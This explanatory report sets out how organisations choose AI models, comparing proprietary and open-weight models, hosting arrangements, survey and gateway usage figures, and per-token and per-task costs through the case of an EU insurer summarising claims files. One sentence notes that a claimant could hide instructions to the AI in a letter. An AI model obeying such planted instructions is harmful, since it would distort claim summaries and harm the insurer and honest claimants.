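# How organisations choose AI models: cost, safety, data residency and control

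## What does an organisation choose when it chooses an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as a summary, a translation or working software. Training one of the most capable models costs far more than almost any business or government department would spend on software, so most organisations use a model that somebody else trained. Some pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each use. Others download a model that its developer has published and run it on machines they rent or own. An organisation therefore chooses an arrangement for using a model as well as the model itself, and that arrangement settles many of the questions its lawyers and accountants will raise.

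An insurer in the European Union might receive 100,000 claims a month. Each file is about 6,000 words long and contains a claim form, letters, a repair estimate and perhaps a doctor's report. A claims handler has to read it before doing anything else. The insurer wants AI to put a half-page summary at the top of every file. The work is repetitive, and the files are full of private information.

### Weights, tokens, inference and fine-tuning

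A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that set how heavily each part of the input counts (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The developer's computers adjust these numbers during training. When training ends, the weights are a file that somebody can copy, sell, steal or publish. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights, according to the model list of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI capabilities. At one byte each they fill 235 gigabytes, and a computer normally has to hold all of that in fast memory while the model runs. Open-weight models range from under one billion weights to nearly three trillion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

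Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. It does not change the model's weights, so the model does not retain the insurer's claims after summarising them. The company that runs the model could still keep the text and train a later model on it, which is why contracts usually have separate terms for storage and for training.

Vendors measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes and produces. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the insurer's 6,000-word file comes to about 8,000 tokens. The summary adds about 400, bringing the total for 100,000 files to 840 million tokens a month. That is modest for a large company. In a late 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of 515 US business and technology leaders at companies with revenue above $500 million, 37% reported using between one and ten billion tokens a month, and 30% reported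 more than ten billion. Many recent models also produce "thinking tokens", rough working that comes before the answer, so the insurer's real total could be well above 840 million.

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. The insurer might take a few thousand summaries by its best claims handlers and train a model on them until the model's summaries follow the same order and use the same terms. Some vendors offer this for proprietary models but keep the altered weights themselves, whereas the insurer can keep the altered weights of an open-weight model.

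### Proprietary and open-weight models

The developer of a proprietary, or closed, model keeps the weights private. Customers send the model text and get text back through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on another company's machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download.

Open source requires more than open weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the work. Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, asks for. The insurer could run, test and alter such a model and still have no way to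 find out what text its developer trained it on.

Published weights also come with a licence. Epoch AI classes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5 as unrestricted, and Google's Gemma 4 31B as open for restricted use only. Developers struggle to enforce such limits once the weights are published. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. Weak enforcement doesn't help a regulated insurer, because its own auditors will read the licence.

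A developer cannot take back weights it has published. If the insurer downloads a model, the same file will work the same way five years later, whatever happens to the developer. But the developer cannot repair a flaw in the insurer's copy, so the insurer has to notice when a corrected version is released and install it.

A buyer cannot tell from the maker's name alone whether a model's weights are public. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B but not those of the larger Qwen3-Max. OpenAI, whose main models are proprietary, published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

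### Five ways to use a model

In the OECD's *AI openness*, the developer of a model is the firm that trains it, and the provider is the cloud company that hosts it. Google and Amazon do both, while Deep Infra, a smaller company, only hosts models that others developed. Organisations usually combine developers and providers in one of five ways.

The simplest option is the developer's own service. The insurer's staff open an app such as ChatGPT, or the insurer's software calls the developer's API, and the model runs on the developer's machines.

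Large cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell proprietary models under licence from their developers. An insurer that already keeps its claims files with one of these companies can add a model to its existing contract and receive one bill.

Hosting firms such as Fireworks and Together run open-weight models that other companies developed, and charge for access through an API. The service looks much like OpenAI's to the insurer's programmers. But any host can offer the same published model, so the insurer can change hosts without changing models.

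The insurer can also rent machines with AI chips in its own cloud account and load an open-weight model there. Its engineers then choose the version and settings, and respond when the system breaks.

Last, the organisation can run the model on its own premises, and buy the hardware, power and cooling as well. These models are nearly always open-weight, because developers of proprietary models seldom let the weights leave machines that they or a licensed cloud company control. Running a model on the premises or in a rented cloud account counts as self-hosting.

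| Way of using a model | Who holds the weights | Who can see the data | Who keeps the service running | How payment works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The developer | The developer | The developer | Per user per month for the app; per token for the API |
| Proprietary model through a large cloud company | The developer, with a licensed copy at the cloud company | The cloud company; the developer only if the contract allows it | The cloud company | Per token, or a fee for reserved capacity |
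| Open-weight model at a hosting firm | Anyone; the host runs its own copy | The hosting firm | The hosting firm | Per token, or per hour for dedicated machines |
| Open-weight model in the organisation's cloud account | The organisation | The organisation; the cloud company has physical control of the machines | The organisation runs the model, the cloud company the hardware | Per hour of machine time, busy or idle |
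| Model on the organisation's premises | The organisation | The organisation and any contractors it lets in | The organisation | Hardware up front, then power, space and staff |

In the table, "can see" means "is technically able to see". The company that runs the machines usually handles the text in readable form at some point, though a contract may forbid it to store or look at the text.

A customer can get the same model in several of these ways. Epoch AI lists test versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 from both DeepSeek's own API and Fireworks. The published weights are the same, but DeepSeek's API sends the customer's text to the Chinese developer, while Fireworks is an American hosting firm. An insurer that rules out "Chinese AI" has to decide whether it means the model or the company that receives its claims data.

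Other companies can also act as intermediaries. OpenRouter connects customers to hundreds of models from dozens of providers through a single interface, and Hugging Face hosts more than three million models for download. Gillin reports that in 2026 the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August, and the chip maker Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in September. An insurer may also get AI inside claims software that it already licenses, which Deloitte counts as a separate category. The software vendor then typically picks the model, and the insurer has to ask which one it is and where it runs.

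### The main suppliers and the gap between them

Three American companies make the leading proprietary models in December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best-known open-weight models come from China: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December.

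*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up its score on an index designed for comparisons over time, then found the first day on which a proprietary model on public sale had reached that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Raschka notes that developers may have stronger models in private, but an insurer cannot buy those.

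The measured lag depends on the date of comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because the model had not changed. An average over many releases varies less. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by about four months since January 2026, a difference of 8 points on its index, or roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

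The gap used to be much wider. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests of the time. Llama 2 had a composite score of 39.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.7. In 2024 Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2025 its estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, was around three months on average. These comparisons use different methods, but they suggest that most of the narrowing came before 2026 and that the lag has since stayed at a few months.

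Open-weight models lag further behind on some skills. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, scored where the leading proprietary models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index it used rest on only a few tests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests on the older GLM-5.2 and found a lag of four to seven months, which makes Epoch AI's figure more credible.

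None of this shows how well a model summarises the insurer's claims. Dheeraj Pandey, whose company DevRev sells customer-support software, told Gillin that open-weight models and frontier models, the most capable available, performed almost equally on DevRev's own test of business tasks. Epoch AI got worse results when it gave six leading models 11 pieces of its own work, such as short research reports and interactive data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met the institute's standards and that the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. Those jobs were longer and more varied than summarising a file, so Pandey's result may be nearer the insurer's case, though he has a commercial interest. The cheapest way to find out is to run a few hundred old claims through both kinds of model and have experienced handlers mark the summaries without knowing which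 is which.

Even with good test scores, the insurer's concerns lead to different choices. An open-weight model at a hosting firm looks attractive on cost, because most claims are for burst pipes and dented doors, which a middling model can probably summarise. Safety may favour a leading proprietary model, since a summary that omits one line of a doctor's report can lead to a wrongly refused claim. A dishonest claimant could also hide instructions to the AI in a letter. A proprietary vendor typically maintains some defences against this, while an insurer that hosts its own model has to add them. To meet its concerns about data location, the insurer would favour machines inside the EU, and perhaps its own machines for medical files, though its staff would then have to keep a somewhat weaker model running at night and at weekends. Control also favours holding the weights, since a vendor can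 retire a model that the insurer has spent months testing, but an insurer that holds the weights has nobody else to call when the summaries go wrong. The insurer could use one model for car claims and another for medical claims, but it would then have two systems to pay for and check.

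## Which models do organisations use, and what reasons do they give?

Nobody keeps a complete count of which AI models organisations use. Venture capital firms survey managers, companies that route customers' requests to models publish their traffic, and Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American businesses, reports what its customers pay for. These sources count different things, so their figures for the open-weight share in August 2026 range from 6% to 58%.

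### Surveys from 2025 and early 2026

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical leaders at large companies and start-ups between 30 June and 10 July 2025. They reported running 13% of their AI work on open-weight models and the rest on proprietary ones. The open-weight share had been 19% six months earlier. Menlo attributed the weak demand for open-weight models to their performance, which it judged to be nine to twelve months behind the best proprietary models, to the difficulty of running them, and to companies' reluctance to send text to Chinese firms' APIs. One respondent had started with Llama and DeepSeek in trial projects, then moved everything to proprietary models because the open-weight ones could not keep up.

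Only 11% of teams had changed vendor over the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had kept the same model. Upgrades within a vendor were fast. A month after Anthropic released Claude 4, 45% of the company's users were on Claude Sonnet 4, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%.

Menlo ran another survey in November 2025, of 495 people who make AI decisions at American companies. The firm's annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put the open-weight share at 11%, and Chinese models at 1% of all use. The drop from 13% in July means little, because that figure measured use and the November figure approximated spending. The report also estimated that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made, up from 53% a year earlier, which means many organisations use models they never chose.

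Proprietary models also came first in Deloitte's survey from the same winter, which counts ready-made software separately, but with a much smaller share. Their share was highest among technology, media and telecoms firms (34%) and mid-sized firms (35%). Respondents disagreed about which kind of model would lead by 2028. Deloitte estimated from its consulting work that proprietary use was 60% to 70% among market leaders, but its clients are not a random sample.

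In January 2026 another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published a survey of 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 81% of these companies were testing or using three or more model families, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, up from 68% less than a year before. 78% had OpenAI's models in everyday use, and 44% had Anthropic's. The 81% includes companies that were only testing a third family, so the share that depended on three or more was lower.

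Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, compared the 81% with Menlo's finding that only 11% of teams changed vendor, and concluded that companies add vendors but rarely replace them. The inference is loose because the two surveys asked different people, but later data support it. Okta (2026), whose software controls staff logins, reported that the share of companies with a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June 2026.

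### The 2026 rise of open-weight models on gateways

A gateway is a service that passes each request from a customer's software to the model the customer has picked. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that handles tens of trillions of tokens a month.

Open-weight models processed 7% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in December 2025, Gillin reports. Their share was 11% in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and Vercel put it at 36% in July. In August they processed a majority of tokens for the first time, at 56%, and the average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). By mid-October their share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

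DeepSeek accounts for much of this. Its models processed under 1% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in April and 22.6% in June. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash alone processed nearly a fifth of all tokens, 70% more than the next model. DeepSeek overtook Google that month, and Vercel traced the change mainly to consumer products. Among personal assistants, DeepSeek's share of tokens more than tripled in a month while Google's fell by more than half. This shift may not reflect how organisations choose models for very different work, such as an insurer's back office.

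The marketplace OpenRouter changed similarly, from a higher starting point. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic for *State of AI* (2025) and found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of the total by late 2025. Among American users, the open-weight share rose from 10% in August 2025 to 58% in August 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *アメリカ企業の｢オープンAI離れ｣｢アンソロピック離れ｣が始まった* (2026), a Japanese translation of a New York Times article. The article also names AT&T, Airbnb and Deloitte among the companies moving to open-weight models.

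Total traffic grew even faster than the open-weight share. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Most of the new traffic came from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. Agents accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% by November 2026. An agent may re-read its earlier work hundreds of times, and each re-reading adds to the count, so a fairly small number of customers with busy agents can change the totals a lot.

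### What most companies were doing

People who advise or run large companies described a slower move to open-weight models. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, an August article for the trade publication IT Brew, Kulp (2026) wrote that these models were "far from the norm" in business AI, apart from niches such as highly regulated industries. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that open-weight models were one of the top three subjects in conversations with clients, but that he did not yet see them in use at scale. Rajeev Singh, who runs the software company Smartsheet, said the company was exploring a few but still relied mostly on models from Anthropic and Amazon.

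Ramp's payment records don't show which model a company runs, so Ramp counts the companies that pay a "model-serving platform", a service that offers many models, including open-weight ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that these companies made up 5.8% of businesses that spent anything on AI in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the August figure at 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses in the data.

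Ramp notes that the platforms also sell access to proprietary models, so the true open-weight figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because a company running an open-weight model in its own cloud account pays Amazon or Microsoft, and the payment looks like any other cloud bill.

The companies that pay these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that buys AI. Of these companies, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp interprets this to mean that cheap models let heavy users do more with AI and had not yet visibly taken business from the two big vendors.

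Among Ramp's customers, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the latest monthly letter by Ramp's lead economist, reports that in October 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, reached 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in one month.

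Kharazian also shows that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses in the data. These are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Claims work is closer to customer service than to software engineering, so an insurer should be careful about copying the biggest spenders.

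Most American businesses had not had to choose an AI model by the spring of 2026. The US Census Bureau's representative survey found that 19.8% had used AI in some business function during the two weeks to 3 May. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this with Ramp's 55.9% for September, which counts any payment for an AI product in the month, and with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use somewhere in their organisation. McKinsey surveyed individuals in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. None of the three figures separates open-weight from proprietary models.

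### Why the figures disagree

Suppose the insurer divides its 840 million monthly tokens between two models in the proportions that Vercel's customers did in August, and pays $840, a round figure chosen to make the sums easy. Open-weight models had 56% of Vercel's tokens that month but only 14% of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. For the insurer that works out as follows:

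- The open-weight model processes 470 million tokens for $118, or $0.25 per million.
- The proprietary model processes 370 million tokens for $722, or $1.95 per million.

The insurer is mainly an open-weight customer by a gateway's token count, but 86% of its spending goes to proprietary models because their tokens cost nearly eight times as much. A survey that asks which models a company uses would count it as a user of both, and in Ramp's data it is one of the few companies that pay a hosting platform. If the insurer downloaded the open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, that use would disappear from the gateway's data and Ramp's count. It would appear instead in download statistics, which record one download however many tokens the model then processes.

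At these prices, open-weight models would need about 89% of tokens to account for half of spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* points out that in Vercel's June figures, open-weight models had 29% of tokens and less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic had 32% of tokens and 61% of spending. The price difference explains how similar shares of tokens can produce such different shares of spending. The spending shares are rough. Databricks, a data-software company that publishes an index of its own gateway's traffic, multiplies tokens by vendors' list prices, which leaves out large customers' negotiated discounts.

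| Source | Date | Whose use | What is counted | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | July 2025 | 150 technical leaders, including some at start-ups | AI work | 13% |
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | 495 decision-makers at US companies | Estimated spending on APIs | 11% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Late 2025 | OpenRouter users worldwide | Tokens | About a third |
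| Toyo Keizai | August 2026 | OpenRouter users in the US | Use | 58% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | August 2026 | Customers of Vercel's gateway | Tokens | 56% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | August 2026 | Customers of Vercel's gateway | Estimated spending | 14% |
| Ramp | August 2026 | US businesses on Ramp that pay for AI | Companies paying a platform that offers open-weight models | 6.4% |

The customers differ as well as the measures. A gateway's main selling point is that it makes changing models easy, so it attracts people who want to do that. A bank with a large direct contract with OpenAI has less need for a gateway, and gateway data don't include the tokens it uses under that contract. OpenRouter also serves hobbyists. More than half of the open-weight use there in 2025 was for role-play and storytelling, and more than half of all use came from outside the United States. Vercel's data probably come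 closer to business use, but its customers are mostly app developers.

The best-known surveys come from investors in AI companies. When they published their surveys, Menlo Ventures had invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI, as both firms disclosed. In November 2025 Menlo estimated that Anthropic took 40% of large companies' spending on models and OpenAI 27%. Two months later Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Costa observes that such estimates differ in the direction that each publisher's investments would predict, and advises against treating any one of them as the truth.

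Differences in method explain part of the gap. Andreessen Horowitz left AI coding start-ups out of its sample, whereas Menlo included both start-ups and large companies and weighted their answers by the size of their applications. Leaving out coding start-ups lowers Anthropic's share because the company is strongest in coding, where Menlo credits it with 54% of the market. Outside data give each survey some support. Wang and colleagues cite the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 companies, of which roughly 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. Ramp's records later showed Anthropic ahead by number of paying businesses, which fits the trend Menlo described.

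Ramp sells software for managing token spending, so it gains when customers worry about their AI bills. OpenRouter and Vercel earn money when customers use many models. Bias is unlikely to be the main cause of the low open-weight shares in the two investors' surveys, since Ramp's payment data and Kulp's interviews also showed little open-weight use at ordinary companies.

### The reasons buyers give

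In 2024 Menlo asked organisations that were moving to a new model why they were switching, and respondents could give more than one reason. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%, as quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. No reason stood out, since only five points separated the first from the last.

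Menlo's July 2025 report concluded that companies switched models for performance, not price. Even when a model became ten times cheaper, builders moved to the newest and best one rather than stay with it to save money. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, over a third of companies preferred proprietary models. Their reasons were how quickly the models improve, their own shortage of AI staff, and data security, which surprised the survey's publishers. The executives also reported that the full cost of open-weight and proprietary models was converging, and that where proprietary models cost more, their abilities justified the difference. When an established software supplier offered an AI product, 65% preferred it because they trusted the supplier, the product fitted their existing systems and it was simpler to buy.

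Buyers who choose open-weight models give other reasons. Fortune (2026) lists lower cost, more scope for fine-tuning, greater control, and more assurance that a vendor is not using the company's data to train a competing product. Fitz Nowlan, who heads AI at the software company SmartBear, gave Kulp a similar list and added faster responses. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said interest comes from businesses in regulated fields such as finance and health care, which need to keep data on their own machines, and from businesses that have a working product and now want to make it cheaper. But in the same interviews, Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, said that setting up an open-weight model takes many early decisions, and was unsure whether to offer customers anything built on a Chinese one.

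Organisations thus cite data security both for using a vendor's hosted models and for running models themselves. An executive with no specialist staff may feel safer with a large vendor's security team, and about 80% of the companies Andreessen Horowitz surveyed were comfortable using models hosted directly by the model developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. A bank with its own data centre and engineers may feel safer when its data stays on its own machines. The insurer has medical files, so it would have to decide whether it trusts its own staff or a vendor more, and a survey percentage for "security" cannot settle that.

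A company may also use several models because none is best at everything. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, began with OpenAI's models alone. Costa recounts that it then ran its own test of legal work, in which seven models beat its original system, three of them from other developers. Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis, so Harvey now sends different tasks to different models. The bank JPMorgan wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor, so it designed its internal AI system to work with models from several.

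### How buyers respond to price

People's survey answers may not match what they do, and price is the easiest reason to check. Aubakirova and colleagues, who worked at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, compared each model's use on OpenRouter from November 2024 to November 2025 with the price customers paid per million tokens, after discounts for repeated text. The trend line was almost flat. Along it, a model 10% cheaper than another had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and a model at a tenth of the price would have about 12% to 17% more.

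Among individual models too, a lower price did not guarantee more use. Customers paid $1.96 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet Claude was used somewhat more. Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B cost about $0.05 and was hardly used. The study suggests that proprietary models are used for high-value work and open-weight models for high-volume, lower-value work, and that a low price does little to increase use of a model that is not good enough.

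However, a flat line across different models doesn't prove that buyers ignore price. Better models usually cost more, and buyers want better models, so quality can hide the effect of price. Measuring how buyers respond to price would require following the same buyers as the price of one model changed. The study also left out customers who use their own vendor accounts through OpenRouter, which may exclude some larger businesses.

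The study described the open-weight share as having settled at 30%, but nine months later it was 58% among OpenRouter's American users. Prices had changed, but open-weight models had also improved, and agents had multiplied the number of tokens used per task. A company that pays a few hundred dollars a month has little reason to shop around, but if agents raise that bill fiftyfold, its finance department will notice. According to Kulp's interviews, the new interest in open-weight models came largely from rising bills of this kind.

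Proprietary vendors also met resistance to their prices. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it was the strongest model on sale and cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that a month later Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent on them, while Sol accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. The businesses in the sample were more technical than average, so Ramp suspects that uptake was even lower elsewhere. Some companies made a cheaper model the default for all staff.

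Ramp's average price per million tokens then fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, and by another 21% in October. In October, spending on tokens from OpenAI rose by only 2.1%, and on those from Anthropic by 0.5%. If spending holds roughly steady while the average price falls by 21%, the number of tokens used must grow by more than a quarter, a far stronger response to price than the 2025 study implied. This calculation overstates the response, because the average price also falls when buyers move to cheaper models, and because use was already growing.

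Organisations therefore now respond more strongly to price when choosing models for high-volume work, though much of their spending still responds weakly to it. The most capable proprietary models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of model spending among Ramp's customers in October, up from 67.7% the month before. Kharazian expects customer-service work to go to faster and cheaper models, and routine claims summaries look more like customer service than like the engineering work that accounts for most of the spending.

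## What does a model cost per finished task?

A cheaper model saves an insurer money only if claims handlers can use its summaries. Vendors quote a price per million tokens, which doesn't include the cost of failed attempts or of the time people spend finding them.

### How a bill adds up

Vendors charge one rate for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). A third, much lower rate applies to cached input, which is text the vendor processed recently and still holds in processed form. OpenAI multiplies each token count by its rate and adds the results. The strongest models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in December 2026. At those rates, the insurer pays 6.4 cents for a model to read an 8,000-token claims file and 1.6 cents for it to write a 400-token summary. That comes to $8,000 a month for 100,000 files.

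Thinking tokens count as output, even when the customer never sees them. If the model writes 2,000 of them before each summary, the monthly bill doubles to $16,000. Customers can often limit thinking. DeepSeek's V4 models think by default, but customers can switch this off, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. For simple tasks, DeepSeek (2026) suggests the lowest of three effort settings.

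Agents cost more because the whole conversation goes back to the model at every step, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. Suppose an agent investigates a suspicious claim in ten steps, starting with the 8,000-token file and gathering another 2,000 tokens after each step. The last call contains 26,000 tokens, but the model reads 170,000 over all ten calls, which costs $1.36 at $8 per million. Twenty steps would cost more than three times as much as ten.

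Caching removes most of that cost. Of the 170,000 tokens, 144,000 repeat earlier text, and at a cached rate of $0.40 per million they cost 6 cents instead of $1.15. Storing text in the cache can cost extra. In September, OpenAI charged 25% more than its normal input price for this. Caching saves the insurer little on its summaries, because only the instructions repeat from one claims file to the next.

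The price of the same tokens also depends on when and where the vendor processes them. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, in which the customer waits longer for results. OpenAI adds 10% to the price of its newer models for processing in a chosen region. It also charges $10 per thousand web searches. The insurer can wait until morning for most summaries. If it could batch all of them at a 50% discount, its $8,000 would fall to $4,000.

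### List prices in December 2026

In July, Anthropic charged $50 for a million output tokens from Fable, about 57 times the price of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was about $0.87 (Gordon, 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists the newest version at $40. DeepSeek charges $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, according to an August report (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Fable therefore costs about ten times as much as V4-Pro at peak hours and twenty times as much off-peak.

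The OpenAI prices below come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) and, for GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's September list. DeepSeek's input prices follow from the yuan price list in 快科技's *DeepSeek-V4系列今日起价格上涨* (2026), where input costs a third as much as output. The last column gives the cost of the insurer's 100,000 files at each price, excluding thinking tokens and discounts.

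| Model | Type | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Insurer's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Frontier, proprietary | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Frontier, proprietary | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Cheaper, proprietary | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Cheaper, proprietary | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $100 |
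| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak (off-peak) | Open-weight | $1.32 ($0.66) | $0.044 ($0.022) | $3.96 ($1.98) | $1,214 ($607) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, peak (off-peak) | Open-weight | $0.44 ($0.22) | $0.014 ($0.007) | $1.32 ($0.66) | $405 ($202) |

The cheapest model in the table is proprietary, and Chinese open-weight models are not always cheap. Gordon lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, more than GPT-6.2 Sol costs now. DeepSeek charges half price outside its peak hours, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in China. In winter, those hours are 2:00 to 5:00 and 7:00 to 11:00 in Paris, so an insurer there would pay the lower price from 11:00 onwards.

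### Why list prices mislead

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output prices, but OpenAI says that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Models with the same prices can differ this much in cost because one takes more steps, thinks longer or re-reads more text. OpenAI chose this comparison, and Fable's results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model, so the cost gap may be much smaller on other work. Even a twofold difference would matter as much to the insurer as the batch discount.

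A higher list price can also overstate the extra cost of a task. GPT-6 Astra came out in September at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, cites an estimate by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Astra cost about 75% more per task at maximum effort, partly because it wrote about 10% fewer output tokens. OpenAI said at launch that it had trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

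The most accurate model may still be a poor buy. Costa cites a 2025 comparison on GAIA, a test of multistep research questions. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 61.8% of the questions correctly, at a cost of $3.54 per correct answer. Agents running on GPT-4.1 answered 53.3% correctly, at $0.98 per correct answer. With Claude, a correct answer at the hardest level cost more than six times as much as one at the easiest. An insurer that bases its budget on a trial with simple claims, such as dented doors, will therefore underestimate the cost of handling disputed injury claims.

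### The price of an attempt, the check and the retry

A better measure than the list price is the cost per finished task:

**cost per finished task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate**

Dividing by the success rate accounts for retries. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs an average of 1.67 attempts per success (1 ÷ 0.6), and the customer pays for every attempt and every check. The formula assumes that checks catch every failure and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

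Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $0.50 and succeeds 95% of the time. If a program can check the answers at no cost, a finished task costs $0.17 with the cheap model and $0.53 with the expensive one. If a person checks each attempt at $2 per check, a finished task costs $3.50 with the cheap model and $2.63 with the expensive one, because the cheap model fails more often and so needs more checks. The two models cost the same per finished task when a check costs about $0.59, or 47 seconds of a checker's time at $45 an hour.

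Costa shows a similar reversal without any checking cost, using July list prices and assumed success rates for an agent that resolves support tickets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs 4.4 cents per attempt and succeeds 12% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 costs 24 cents and succeeds 75% of the time. Each resolved ticket therefore costs 37 cents with Flash-Lite and 32 cents with Sonnet. Adding a $2 check to each attempt would raise these to about $17 and $3.

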